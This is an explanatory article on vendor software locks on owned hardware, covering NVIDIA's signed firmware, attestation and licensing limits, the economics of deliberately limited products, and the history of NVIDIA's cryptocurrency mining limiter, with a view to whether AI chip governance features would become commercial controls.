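# Vendor software locks on owned hardware, and whether AI chip governance features would become commercial controls

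## What is a software lock on hardware the customer owns?

In February 2021 the chip company NVIDIA released a graphics card, the GeForce RTX 3060, whose software detects when the owner is mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum and cuts the mining rate by about half. NVIDIA said in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) that it wanted the cards to reach gamers, and it announced a separate line of processors for professional miners.

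A software lock is a limit in a driver, in firmware or in a licence check that stops an owner from using a capability the hardware physically has. The mining limit on NVIDIA's RTX 3060 is an example. The card could mine at full speed, and NVIDIA soon released, by mistake, a developer driver that lifted the limit in some configurations, as PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter* reported.

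Makers of phones, printers and computers use such locks to charge different buyers different prices, to keep customers dependent, or to keep devices secure. Policy researchers have proposed similar limits for AI chips, the processors on which companies train and run AI models. A chip governance feature, which researchers also call a hardware-enabled mechanism, is a function on an AI chip that verifies or enforces public rules, such as a ban on exports to certain countries. The proposals raise the question of whether a feature that a government wanted for a public purpose would also enforce the vendor's prices and terms, and whether anything could prevent that.

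### Where a vendor can set a limit

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but weather simulation, gene sequencing and deep learning need much the same arithmetic. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how NVIDIA's H100, a GPU for data centres, starts up and protects data. It describes the modern GPU as a general-purpose computing device with its own memory in the package. The parts most relevant to software locks are a few small control processors on the same chip, separate from the units that do the customer's calculations. These processors run NVIDIA's code, and they start the GPU, manage it and protect its keys.

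A vendor can set a limit at several levels. The lowest level is fuses, tiny elements in the silicon that the factory sets once and nobody can reset. A fuse can permanently switch off part of a chip, so that neither the vendor nor the owner can turn it back on. It can also store a secret key, which matters more here because it lets the vendor recognise the chip years after selling it. The next level is firmware, software stored on the device that starts and controls it. Above that is the driver, which runs on the computer's main processor and lets the operating system use the GPU. Some drivers also check with a licence server, a machine on the network that grants permissions. The last level is the written licence terms, which don't physically prevent any use.

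### From power-on to refusal

Suppose a company owns an NVIDIA data-centre GPU and wants to run professional 3D graphics on it. The chip can do this, but NVIDIA sells the licence for that use, RTX Virtual Workstation, separately.

On NVIDIA's recent Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, the first code to run at power-on is NVIDIA's own. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes how a dedicated security processor starts from read-only memory, independently of the main processor, and completes its own checks before the driver is ready to communicate with it. The owner has no control over this stage beyond switching the machine on.

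The driver then sends the security processor the location of a firmware file, a hash (a short fingerprint of the file), a public key and a signature. This is code signing, a cryptographic check that lets a device run only software approved by whoever holds the signing key. The vendor makes the signature with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can forge one without the private key, and changing a single bit of the file makes the check fail. If the signature is valid, the security processor starts the firmware, which authenticates the next, larger piece in the same way, a process engineers call a chain of trust. The owner can send the processor any file, but it will run only if the vendor has signed it.

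This has affected owners for more than a decade. In *NVIDIA Falcon Microprocessor Security* (2014), NVIDIA engineer Ritger told the developers of Nouveau, an open-source driver maintained outside the company, that some functions of the chip would now be open only to firmware signed by NVIDIA. The set of restricted functions was small, and Ritger expected it to grow slowly. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, the most privileged firmware now has "access to pretty much everything on the chip". So an owner who writes a complete replacement for NVIDIA's driver still depends on NVIDIA for the signed firmware underneath it.

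The chip can also prove its identity. Gu and colleagues explain that NVIDIA burns a unique, unchangeable identity key into a fuse during manufacture, and that only one security processor on the chip can access it. The GPU derives a second key from this one and measurements of its firmware, then uses the second key to sign a report on its own state. This is called attestation, which means that a chip signs a statement about its identity, software or configuration that a remote party can verify. Nearly every step of the verification depends on NVIDIA. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates up to NVIDIA's own root certificate, queries an NVIDIA service to check whether the company has revoked any of them, and compares the measurements with reference values from another NVIDIA service. A customer can decide whether to request attestation and whether to act on the result, but only NVIDIA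 can vouch for the chip.

According to *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), NVIDIA's attestation requires data-centre parts, so a tenant on a consumer card cannot use it, and it does not show where a machine physically is. Attestation also usually serves the customer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup in which someone renting a GPU checks the software on it before trusting it with data, and the GPU releases its session keys only after the check succeeds.

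The workstation licence works more simply. An administrator copies a token file from NVIDIA's licensing portal onto the machine, and the driver's licensing service uses it to request a licence over the network. According to NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*, a GPU that gets no licence starts at full capability, but after 20 minutes the driver caps the frame rate at 15 frames a second and slows programs that use CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general computation on GPUs. After 24 hours the cap drops to 3 frames a second and CUDA stops working. The driver imposes these limits without changing the chip. According to NVIDIA's *About GRID Licensing Reference*, they end once the system acquires a licence.

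Owners have more room to get around a lock in the driver. The driver runs on the owner's own computer, under an operating system the owner controls, so a skilled person can try an older version or attempt to alter the check. Vendors can respond by tying the driver's check to the layers below it. According to a statement printed in PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*, NVIDIA did this on the RTX 3060 with a "secure handshake" between driver, silicon and firmware.

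NVIDIA enforces some licences only by contract, with no technical check. For example, a company that gives a whole GPU to one virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) and runs ordinary office applications on it is required to have a cheaper class of licence. The virtual machine never fetches a licence from the server, but NVIDIA's diagnostic tool still reports the product as licensed. An owner who has not paid can therefore keep using the GPU this way, at some legal risk.

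A setting becomes a lock when changing it takes a signature or permission that the owner cannot produce, so not every setting in this system is a lock. The same security processor gives access to stored settings, which its designers call "knobs", for features such as memory error correction and confidential computing, a mode that encrypts a customer's data while the GPU works on it. Software can change these settings without new firmware, and an administrator may have good reasons to do so.

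### The hardware is sold, the software licensed

The vendor's control after the sale rests on a legal distinction as well as on cryptography. The Congressional Research Service's *Repair, Modification, or Resale of Software-Enabled Consumer Electronic Devices*, a 2016 report for members of the US Congress, explains that the buyer of a device that contains software owns the hardware but may receive only a licence (a limited legal permission) to use the software. Under the first-sale doctrine, a copyright owner who sells a copy of a work loses control over what happens to that copy, which is why anyone may resell a used book. The doctrine does not cover a copy that the copyright owner has only licensed.

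NVIDIA's February 2025 driver licence shows how much control a vendor can keep over hardware it has sold. The licence is revocable and non-transferable, and NVIDIA has no duty to provide updates. Users may run the firmware only on NVIDIA hardware, and they may not deploy the software for GeForce cards in a data centre. They also may not bypass "any technical limitation" in the software, a phrase broad enough to make bypassing any lock NVIDIA adds a breach of contract. The licence ends automatically and without notice if the user breaks any term or joins a legal proceeding against NVIDIA over the software, and the user must then destroy every copy. A company that lost its licence this way would still own its GPUs but could do very little with them.

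Updates give the vendor a second way to control hardware it has sold. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA typically bundles firmware with its driver releases, so one download can change how a card behaves at both levels. When NVIDIA introduced the mining limit, it could in principle have slowed cards that people already owned. PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'* reports that the company said it would not, and suggests that doing so might have had legal repercussions. An owner can decline an update, but then misses the fixes and new features that come with it.

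Courts have not enforced such terms consistently. A US appeals court held in 1996 that take-it-or-leave-it licences like these are binding unless ordinary contract law gives a reason to reject them. The Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic (2017) noted that some courts have refused to enforce them, because the terms were too one-sided or because clicking a button did not form a contract, but that courts have enforced them in at least as many cases. When the terms are enforced, the clinic observed, licensors, rather than elected representatives, decide what rights consumers have.

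The US Copyright Office studied software in consumer products in 2016 and, as Intellectual Property Watch (2016) reported, found only limited evidence that licences restricted resale and similar activities in practice. It thought existing case law could settle the question of ownership versus licensing. These findings are evidence against the more alarming accounts, but the study looked at everyday consumer goods and left aside whether copyright law should override some licence terms.

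A court's likely ruling also matters less when the vendor doesn't need to go to court. To enforce a contract, a vendor has to find the breach, sue and win. With a lock, the feature stays off and the customer has to complain. In *The Tethered Economy*, Hoofnagle, Kesari and Perzanowski argue that when products stay linked to their seller after purchase, automated enforcement replaces legal process, so rights that exist on paper may disappear in practice.

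### Four aims, one mechanism

The workstation licence is an example of market segmentation, which means dividing buyers into groups and charging each a different price for the same or nearly the same product. The firm with the 3D graphics pays more for a GPU it already has than the firm with the office applications does. Vendors use other locks to create lock-in, a customer's dependence on one vendor because switching, repairing or reselling has become costly. The Congressional Research Service mentions coffee makers that reject other companies' pods, printers that reject generic toner, and phones that will not connect to a rival network even after the contract ends.

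The third aim is security, and it is often sincere. The signature check that blocks an owner's firmware also blocks an intruder's, which helps protect anyone who rents a GPU from a stranger. The last aim is compliance with the law. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes that AI chips carry a security module that stops them from working without an up-to-date operating licence. Such a licence is a signed permission, usually with an expiry date, without which a chip won't work or runs at reduced capacity. The authorities could then cut off a chip acquired in breach of export controls.

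CNAS compares the operating licence to the product licences that unlock proprietary software, and says that hardware licences of this kind are already in commercial use. It adds that much of the necessary technology is present on chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA. One of its examples is the iPhone, where on-chip mechanisms stop people from installing unauthorised applications. This protects users from malicious software, but it also lets Apple decide which applications are authorised.

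A chip that needs a new signed licence every month could serve all four aims. The issuer could withhold the licence because the customer has not paid for a higher tier, because the customer has connected the chip to a competitor's equipment, because the firmware has a dangerous flaw, or because a smuggler took the chip across a border. In each case the chip performs the same calculation, finds no valid signature, and stops. Nothing in the hardware shows why the issuer withheld the licence. In CNAS's proposal, the issuer could be the manufacturer or a regulator.

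Commercial locks and public ones differ in strength. CNAS warns that vendors do not typically design the commercial versions to withstand a well-funded attacker who has physical access to the chip, and it estimates that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to harden them. This difference does little to protect customers, because a lock that can stop a state-backed smuggler will also stop a buyer who only wants to avoid a fee.

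Function creep is the spread of a technology or rule from its stated purpose to others. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, argues that such a change is contestable because it transforms the system while looking like a small step. An essay from the AI Now Institute objects that definitions like this one treat creep as an exception, when the possibility of adding new functions is a core feature of such systems and people should expect it. For a licence check on a chip, the objection seems right about the engineering, since nobody has to alter the check to give it a second purpose. Whether anyone would give it one depends on who holds the signing key and what they stand to gain or lose by using it.

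## When does selling a deliberately limited chip help buyers, and when does it harm them?

A vendor that holds the key to a lock gains mainly by being able to charge different prices, which doesn't always hurt buyers. In 1990 IBM released the LaserPrinter E, a cheaper version of its laser printer that ran at half the speed. According to the University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017), PC Magazine found that the two machines were identical except for a few extra chips that IBM had added, at its own expense, to slow the cheaper one.

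Intel did much the same with its 486 processor. In a Microprocessor Report column, Tredennick (1991) listed three parts that Intel made from essentially the same piece of silicon. The full 486DX cost $588. The 486SX, in which Intel had disabled the floating-point unit (the circuitry for fast arithmetic on fractional numbers), cost $258. The 487SX, a full-function upgrade for 486SX owners, cost $799.

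OS/2 Museum's *Lies, Damn Lies, and Wikipedia* casts doubt on the popular story that Intel made the cheaper 486SX from chips with broken floating-point units to avoid wasting them. Intel was shipping the 486DX in volume from late 1989 but introduced the 486SX only in mid-1991, so it could not have sold rejects as 486SXs in the months when defects would have been most common. Someone claiming to have worked on the chip said the 486 always had a mechanism for permanently disabling the floating-point unit after production. Intel has not confirmed this, but it fits the dates better.

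Software makes this kind of limit cheaper to impose and easy to reverse. The Groningen article's recent example is Tesla, which sold a 60 kWh car with the same battery as its 75 kWh model and capped the capacity in software. Tesla lifted the cap when drivers in Florida had to evacuate.

*Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996) gave these products their name. It documents many instances of manufacturers damaging part of their output to charge different prices, and shows that the practice can be a Pareto improvement, meaning that it makes some people better off and nobody worse off. This can happen even though the damaged version costs no less to make, because a vendor with only one version to sell may set a price that shuts some customers out.

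### A hundred gamers and fifty data centres

Suppose a graphics card costs its vendor $300 to make. A hundred gamers would each pay up to $600 for the full card, or $550 for a version with a lock that barely affects games. Fifty data-centre buyers would each pay up to $2,000 for the full card, or $800 for the locked one. Each buyer wants one card, and the vendor can't tell from an order which kind of buyer placed it.

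Without a lock, the vendor has to charge everyone one price. At $600 everybody buys, and the vendor makes $300 on each of 150 cards, or $45,000. At $2,000 only the data centres buy, and it makes $1,700 on each of 50 cards, or $85,000. It therefore charges $2,000, and the gamers don't buy a card.

With a lock, the vendor can sell the limited card to gamers for $550. But it can no longer charge $2,000 for the full card, because a data-centre buyer could buy the limited card instead, which is worth $800 to them, and come out $250 ahead. To sell that buyer the full card, the vendor has to offer the same $250 gain, so it cuts the price to $1,750. Profit rises to $97,500. The data centres pay less than before, the gamers get a card at a price they are willing to pay, and no buyer is worse off.

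If there are ten data-centre buyers instead of fifty, a vendor without a lock would make a profit of $17,000 by charging $2,000 and $33,000 by charging $600, so it sells everyone the full card for $600. With a lock, it makes $39,500 by charging gamers $550 and data centres $1,750, as before. The data centres then pay almost three times what they would have paid without the lock, and the gamers get a worse card.

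The table gives the totals. Total surplus is the vendor's profit plus the buyers' gains, where a buyer's gain is what the card is worth to them minus its price. The gamers' gain is zero in every row, because they either pay exactly what the card is worth to them or don't buy.

| Case | Limited card | Full card | Vendor's profit | Data centres' gain | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 data centres, no lock | not sold | $2,000 | $85,000 | $0 | $85,000 |
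| 50 data centres, lock | $550 | $1,750 | $97,500 | $12,500 | $110,000 |
| 50 data centres, limited card useless to them | $550 | $2,000 | $110,000 | $0 | $110,000 |
| 10 data centres, no lock | not sold | $600 | $33,000 | $14,000 | $47,000 |
| 10 data centres, lock | $550 | $1,750 | $39,500 | $2,500 | $42,000 |

With ten data centres, the lock costs buyers $11,500. The vendor collects $6,500 of that, and the other $5,000 is lost because the lock makes each of a hundred gamers' cards worth $50 less to its owner.

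The effect of the lock depends on what the vendor would have done without it. With these numbers, a vendor with 21 or fewer data-centre buyers would have sold to everyone at $600, and one with 22 or more would have sold only to data centres. The lock is profitable with 5 to 99 data-centre buyers, but within that range it destroys $5,000 of value if there are 21 or fewer and adds $25,000 if there are 22 or more. Outsiders never observe the price the vendor would have charged without the lock, so a vendor can always say that its cheap product would not otherwise exist.

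*£ecture$ on Pri¢ing* (McAfee, 2006) gives a partial test, taken from the economist Hal Varian. When a seller moves from one price to several for the same good, welfare can rise only if total output rises. If output stays flat, the new prices move goods away from people who value them more. If the new prices open up a previously unserved market, they can leave every buyer at least as well off. The example fits this test, since sales rise from 50 to 150 in the first case and stay at 110 in the second. A damaged good needs a stricter test, however, because some of the units sold are worse. Selling more cards doesn't prove a benefit if many of the buyers would otherwise have had the full card.

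Another argument for unequal prices, which doesn't depend on unserved markets, is that the vendor has to recover the cost of designing the chip. That cost is large, and a price equal to the unit cost would never recover it. In McAfee's notes, a regulator who wants the greatest benefit for society but has to let the firm break even would also charge more to the customers who respond least to price, as a monopolist does, but with smaller markups. Data centres paying more than gamers is therefore not in itself a sign of abuse, though this doesn't settle whether the size of the difference is justified.

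### Why the lock has to hurt some buyers more than others

McAfee (2007), in *Pricing Damaged Goods*, worked out when a deliberately worse version is profitable, assuming that it costs as much to make as the good one. Take a buyer who values the full product at *v* and the limited one at *λ(v)*, and call the unit cost *c*. The quantity that matters is

(*λ(v)* − *c*) / (*v* − *c*),

which is the value above cost that survives in the limited version, as a share of the value above cost in the full one. If this share falls as *v* rises, around the price the vendor would charge for the full product alone, then selling both versions is profitable. If it never falls, the vendor should sell only the full product. In the example the share is 250/300, or 83%, for gamers and 500/1,700, or 29%, for data centres, so the lock is a good one from the vendor's point of view.

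A cruder limit that slowed the card at everything would not work for the vendor. If it made the card worth 10% less to every buyer, a gamer would pay up to $540 and a data centre up to $1,800. At a price of $540, data centres would value the limited card at $1,260 more than its price, so the vendor could charge no more than $740 for the full one. It would make $46,000, far below the $85,000 it gets by ignoring gamers. Vendors therefore look for a limit that affects one use, such as mining or data-centre work, and leaves games alone. One of McAfee's examples is the discount air fare that requires a Saturday night away, which puts off business travellers who want to be home by the weekend but hardly affects holidaymakers.

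The ideal limit, in McAfee's analysis, makes the cheap version worth no more to the high-value customer than to the low-value one. Suppose, then, that the vendor tightens its lock until the limited card is useless to data centres. They no longer have a tempting alternative, so the full price goes back to $2,000 and profit rises from $97,500 to $110,000. (The lock needn't actually go that far. Bringing the card's value to data centres down from $800 to $550 would do it.)

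Stricter enforcement earns this vendor the extra $12,500, so that is the most it would spend to get it. The whole gain comes from the data centres, and total surplus doesn't change. The sum matters for AI chips because if a government required a tamper-resistant check and allowed the vendor to use it, the vendor would collect the gain without paying for the whole check.

A leaky lock helps data centres, up to a point. If somebody publishes a partial bypass that makes the limited card worth $1,000 to data centres, the vendor has to cut the price of the full card to $1,550, and its profit drops to $87,500. But once the bypass makes the limited card worth more than $1,050 to data centres, the vendor earns more by withdrawing it and going back to charging everyone $2,000 for the full card. Each data centre then loses the $250 it was gaining while the lock was intact. Gamers go without a card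 but are no worse off, because they had been paying exactly what the limited card was worth to them.

Ideally, the vendor would sell the full card to both groups, charging gamers $600 and data centres $2,000. It would make $115,000, and no capability would go to waste. But a gamer could then resell the card to a data centre for far more than $600. Sellers can forbid resale by contract, and NVIDIA has tried a similar restriction, on use rather than resale, by banning its GeForce driver from data centres. Such contracts are hard to enforce. McAfee admits in his lecture notes that he has sold textbooks that publishers gave him for free on condition that he not sell them. A lock solves the vendor's problem by making the gamer's card worth little to data centres, whoever sells it.

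### What the price of a real card includes

NVIDIA's Blackwell generation includes the GeForce RTX 5090, a gaming card, and the RTX PRO 6000, a professional card. Locks account for only some of the large price gap between them.

| | GeForce RTX 5090 | RTX PRO 6000 (workstation model) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 32 GB | 96 GB, with error correction |
| AI arithmetic, trillions of operations a second | 3,352 | 4,000 |
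| Price at launch | about $2,000 | about $8,550 |
| Recent price | about $6,000 or more (November 2026) | $16,000 (August 2026) |

The gaming card's specifications come from Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090*. The professional card's memory figure comes from Mujtaba (2026), *NVIDIA's 96 GB RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Is Now Over 50% More*, and its speed, error correction and August price come from Darth Sahara (2026), *Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell подорожала до $16 000*. Its launch price is calculated from Liu (2026), *Nvidia raises RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell GPU pricing to $13,250*, who put the June price 55% above it.

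The RTX PRO 6000 also comes in a Server edition for data centres. An automatically written brief, DoNews' *英伟达RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell官方售价涨至13250美元* (2026), reported third-party offers of up to $14,999 for this edition in June, when the workstation model cost $13,250. This thin evidence suggests that the data-centre version doesn't cost vastly more than the workstation one.

Memory is the clearest physical difference. The professional card has 64 GB more, which no driver can add to an RTX 5090. The fast links that join GPUs in a large AI cluster are also hardware. The 19% difference in arithmetic speed is harder to classify, since it could come from circuits that the factory switched off, from clock speeds or from a firmware limit, and the published figure doesn't show which. Error correction is also ambiguous, because on NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs it is a stored setting that software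 can change, so its absence from a cheaper card wouldn't prove that the hardware is missing.

NVIDIA's terms and services contain the limits that plainly don't come from the hardware, and these limits don't save it the cost of a component. The driver licence bars the use of GeForce software in data centres, and NVIDIA's attestation requires data-centre chips.

The price gap is a poor measure of the value of these restrictions. At launch the professional card cost more than four times as much as the gaming card, or about $89 per gigabyte of memory against $62. Both prices have since risen sharply. In November Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* put the cheapest air-cooled RTX 5090 cards at three times the list price or more, and TechRadar's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 disappears from Lenovo and HP* reported one on Amazon at $7,679.80. Even at $6,000, the gaming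 card costs about $188 per gigabyte, against about $167 for the professional card at its August price. The comparison is rough because it sets shops' asking prices against NVIDIA's own price from three months earlier, but the professional card's premium per gigabyte seems to have disappeared while the licence terms stayed in place.

A shortage of memory chips is behind much of this. The Next Web reported that the card makers Asus and Gigabyte blamed it for their price rises, and that Asus refused to fill one order for an RTX 5090 at $4,429 and then listed the same card at $4,982. Shortages also weaken the case for damaged goods. In the worked example, the vendor could make as many cards as it liked at $300 each. If it had memory for only fifty, it would sell all fifty to data centres at a profit of $1,700 each, and the lock would not help gamers.

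### Lock-in begins after the sale

A 486SX owner who found that a program needed floating-point arithmetic could buy Intel's 487SX for $799. That was $211 more than a 486DX, which would have provided the same capability for $588. Including the $258 for the original 486SX, the two chips cost $1,057. Tredennick called the scheme "blatantly avaricious". One would expect a seller to charge an extra $211 or so when the customer already has a computer built around the cheaper chip.

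Lock-in differs from the harm of a high price for the full version because it affects buyers who have already paid. In the worked example, all the buyers know what the limited card can't do and compare prices before they pay. Suppose instead that a data centre already owns one vendor's cards, and switching to a rival's would cost a total of $400 a card, including rewritten software and retrained staff. Economists call this a switching cost. The vendor can now add charges of nearly $400 a card for licences, support or repairs before leaving becomes cheaper. These charges don't open up a new market, so the argument for selling the damaged card doesn't apply to them.

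*Exercising Market Power in Proprietary Aftermarkets* (Borenstein, MacKie-Mason and Netz, 1996) describes manufacturers' standard defense. The manufacturer usually concedes that it controls the aftermarket, the trade in parts and service for machines it has already sold, but argues that it wouldn't exploit this control because customers would see the high prices and buy another brand. This argument is reasonable where customers can work out a machine's lifetime cost and the vendor depends on new sales. It is much weaker when the vendor has many old customers and few new ones to lose, or when buyers can't foresee the charges.

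The leading American case on this point is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Eastman Kodak Co. v. Image Technical Services, Inc., et al* (1992). Independent companies had begun to service Kodak's copiers and micrographic equipment. Kodak then adopted policies that restricted their supply of replacement parts and made it harder for them to compete with its own repair service. Eighteen of them sued in 1987, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ISO Litigation Legacy of Eastman Kodak Co. v* (2012). They alleged that Kodak had monopolised the service market and had unlawfully tied its parts to its service by requiring customers who wanted the parts to take the service too.

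Kodak argued that it could not have power over parts because it faced competition in selling copiers. The Court disagreed, six to three. It held that a manufacturer without significant power in the market for machines could still have enough power over parts to be liable, because switching costs kept owners from leaving and the cost of getting information kept them from seeing the problem in advance. The ruling meant that courts could not dismiss such claims merely because the original machines faced competition, but it did not make every restriction on parts illegal.

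Lawyers have since disagreed about how far the decision reaches. FindLaw's *Information Costs, Lifecycle Costs, Switching Costs, and Lock-In* argued for using these market imperfections widely as evidence of market power. The dissenting justices had feared a torrent of litigation, but Faegre Drinker's *The Fall of the Kodak Aftermarket Doctrine* (2004) described the doctrine as "dying a slow death in the lower courts".

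In the Kodak case, the company changed its parts policy after independent repair was established, so customers who had chosen a copier with that repair service in mind could not have accounted for the change when they bought it. A firmware update or new licence term can similarly change a GPU's running cost years after the sale. If Faegre Drinker's reading is right, an owner who sued over such a change in the United States could cite *Kodak* but could not count on winning.

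## How did NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining work, and why did it fail?

NVIDIA's mining limit closely resembles the lock in the worked example because it slowed cryptocurrency mining on a graphics card but did not slow games. NVIDIA introduced it in February 2021 and dropped it about twenty months later. By then miners had worked around most of it, and Ethereum, the cryptocurrency it targeted, had stopped using mining.

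### Why miners wanted gaming cards

Until September 2022, the cryptocurrency Ethereum used proof of work to decide who could add the next block of transactions to its shared record. Computers raced to solve a puzzle by trial and error, and the winner earned coins. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025) describes the steps. The computer combines data from the new block with a guessed number and scrambles them into a short string, called a hash. The string points to a place in a dataset of about 4 GB, which is stored in the graphics card's memory. The computer reads the data there, mixes it into the string, and repeats the lookup 64 times. If the final value is low enough, the guess wins. Otherwise, the computer tries another number. A card's hash rate is the number of guesses it can test per second.

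These lookups jump around the card's memory, so the hash rate depends mostly on how fast the card can read it. This was partly deliberate. According to *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues, 2023), some cryptocurrencies chose puzzles that resist specialised mining chips so that more people could take part. Consumer graphics cards turned out to be the most efficient machines for these puzzles.

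Ethereum's price rose from about $240 to a peak of $4,000 in the year to May 2021, and miners bought graphics cards in bulk. The analyst Peddie, in *Crypto-mining's half a billion dollar impact on AIB sales*, estimated that miners and speculators took about a quarter of the better graphics cards shipped in the first quarter of 2021, about 700,000 cards worth $500 million. He compared card sales with PC sales and attributed the excess over the usual ratio to mining, but admitted that this method was less precise during a general shortage of parts. Kiffer and colleagues cite an estimate that Ethereum miners bought at least 10% of all GPUs made between October 2020 and March 2022.

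The RTX 3080 had a list price of $699 but sold for up to $2,400, according to The Economist's *Crypto-miners are probably to blame for the graphics-chip shortage*. The article also found that secondhand card prices closely tracked Ethereum's price. Peddie noted that most of the markup went to distributors, shops and speculators, not NVIDIA.

### Recognising a miner

NVIDIA disclosed little about how its limiter detected mining, beyond saying that the driver looked for "specific attributes" of Ethereum's algorithm. When the driver found them, it slowed the GPU and its memory, according to Peddie's *Nvidia takes steps to protect gaming business*. In tests reported in bit-tech's *GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate unleashed by development driver* (2021), an RTX 3060 computed 21.7 million hashes a second with the limit and more than 41 million without it.

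Ethereum mining consists almost entirely of random reads from memory, which makes it easy to tell apart from games and even from other kinds of computation (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070*). Smith's publication, AnandTech, had never seen the limit slow an RTX 3060 doing anything else. NVIDIA relied on signature checks and the handshake between driver, silicon and firmware to protect the limit.

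Miners could instead buy NVIDIA's Cryptocurrency Mining Processors, or CMP cards, which had no display outputs and so were useless for gaming. The first four models could reach 26, 36, 45 and 86 million hashes a second, according to DV Hardware. The limit therefore made an RTX 3060 slower at mining than all four, when it would otherwise have beaten two of them.

The mining cards sold well only briefly. They brought in $155 million in the quarter that ended in early May 2021 and $266 million in the next. NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results* reported $105 million for the quarter to October and $24 million for the quarter to January 2022. The four quarters' total of $550 million was about 2% of NVIDIA's revenue for the year. The company called sales in the following two quarters "nominal". Tyson, in *Nvidia reports record revenue of $7.10bn but CMP sales divebombed*,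 could not tell from NVIDIA's statements whether sales fell because the company had cut production or because miners had stopped buying.

### Twenty months of workarounds

The table shows how much of a limited card's full Ethereum speed its owner could get.

| Date | Event | Share of full speed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | RTX 3060 goes on sale with the limit | about 50% |
| March 2021 | NVIDIA releases driver 470.05 by mistake | up to 100% on the RTX 3060, in some configurations |
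| May 2021 | NVIDIA ships revised cards | about 50% on the new cards |
| August 2021 | Mining software partly overcomes the limit | 70% |
| May 2022 | Mining software fully overcomes it on most models | 100% |
| Later in 2022 | Mining software partly overcomes the last version | 90% on the two remaining models |
| 15 September 2022 | Ethereum ends mining | no Ethereum left to mine |
| October 2022 | NVIDIA's new drivers leave out the limit | 100% |

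NVIDIA itself caused the first failure by releasing driver 470.05, a test version for developers and people who try early releases of Windows. The driver lacked part of the limiter's code, which made it the first official RTX 3060 driver that let owners avoid the limit. NVIDIA withdrew it and said that it "inadvertently included code used for internal development", but copies were already circulating (HotHardware, *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*). The withdrawal could not undo the mistake, because the driver had no expiry date and carried a genuine NVIDIA signature, so the cards accepted it (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*).

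The driver did less damage than it might have, because it was for Windows, whereas industrial miners mostly use Linux, and because only one card ran at full speed in a machine with several. But Smith estimated that an RTX 3060 without the limit could earn about $5 a day in profit, which was enough to interest someone with a single card.

In May NVIDIA began selling a revised RTX 3060 and limited versions of the RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti. Their firmware did not work with drivers older than a set version. NVIDIA's Wuebbling wrote in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that the boxes of the three newly limited models would carry the label "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR. Smith thought NVIDIA probably needed the label for legal reasons, because it was removing an ability the original versions had. NVIDIA did not limit the RTX 3090. At $1,500, that card gave miners a lower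 return, so fewer of them wanted it. By early 2022 nearly all the desktop gaming cards NVIDIA shipped from that generation had the limit.

Some miners switched to other coins, which the limiter did not target. By September 2021, Ethereum was no longer the most profitable choice on a limited card, according to TechSpot (2021). Others used improved software. The mining platform NiceHash's software reached 70% of full Ethereum speed in August 2021, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022). In May 2022 it reached 100% on every limited model except the RTX 3050 and the 12 GB RTX 3080, which had a newer version of the limiter. Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* later reported 90% on those two.

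Between these two advances, criminals tried to extort NVIDIA into removing the limit. In February 2022 a group calling itself Lapsus$, which included teenagers, said it had stolen a terabyte of NVIDIA's data. *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, describes the case without naming NVIDIA in its main text. The attackers threatened to publish confidential data unless the company issued an update that removed the mining limit. When that failed, they offered to sell a bypass for $1 million plus a share of the proceeds, and the board could not establish whether anyone paid. PortSwigger's *Nvidia hackers allegedly attempting to blackmail company into open-sourcing GPU drivers* reported that they also demanded that NVIDIA make its drivers open source.

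The attackers released about 150 GB of data, including two code-signing certificates that criminals later used to sign malware. It is unknown whether the theft also helped miners. NiceHash announced its full unlock about two months later and, according to Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock*, did not reveal how it worked.

On 15 September 2022 Ethereum switched to proof of stake, in which coin holders approve transactions instead of miners. Kiffer and colleagues found that at least 12% of Ethereum's former mining power was mining other coins more than five months later, for about an eighth of the earlier reward. In October NVIDIA removed the limit from its new Windows driver without mentioning the change in the release notes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). KitGuru's *Nvidia removes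 Lite Hash Rate limiter with its latest graphics driver* reported the same of the Linux driver.

### Whom the limit was meant to help

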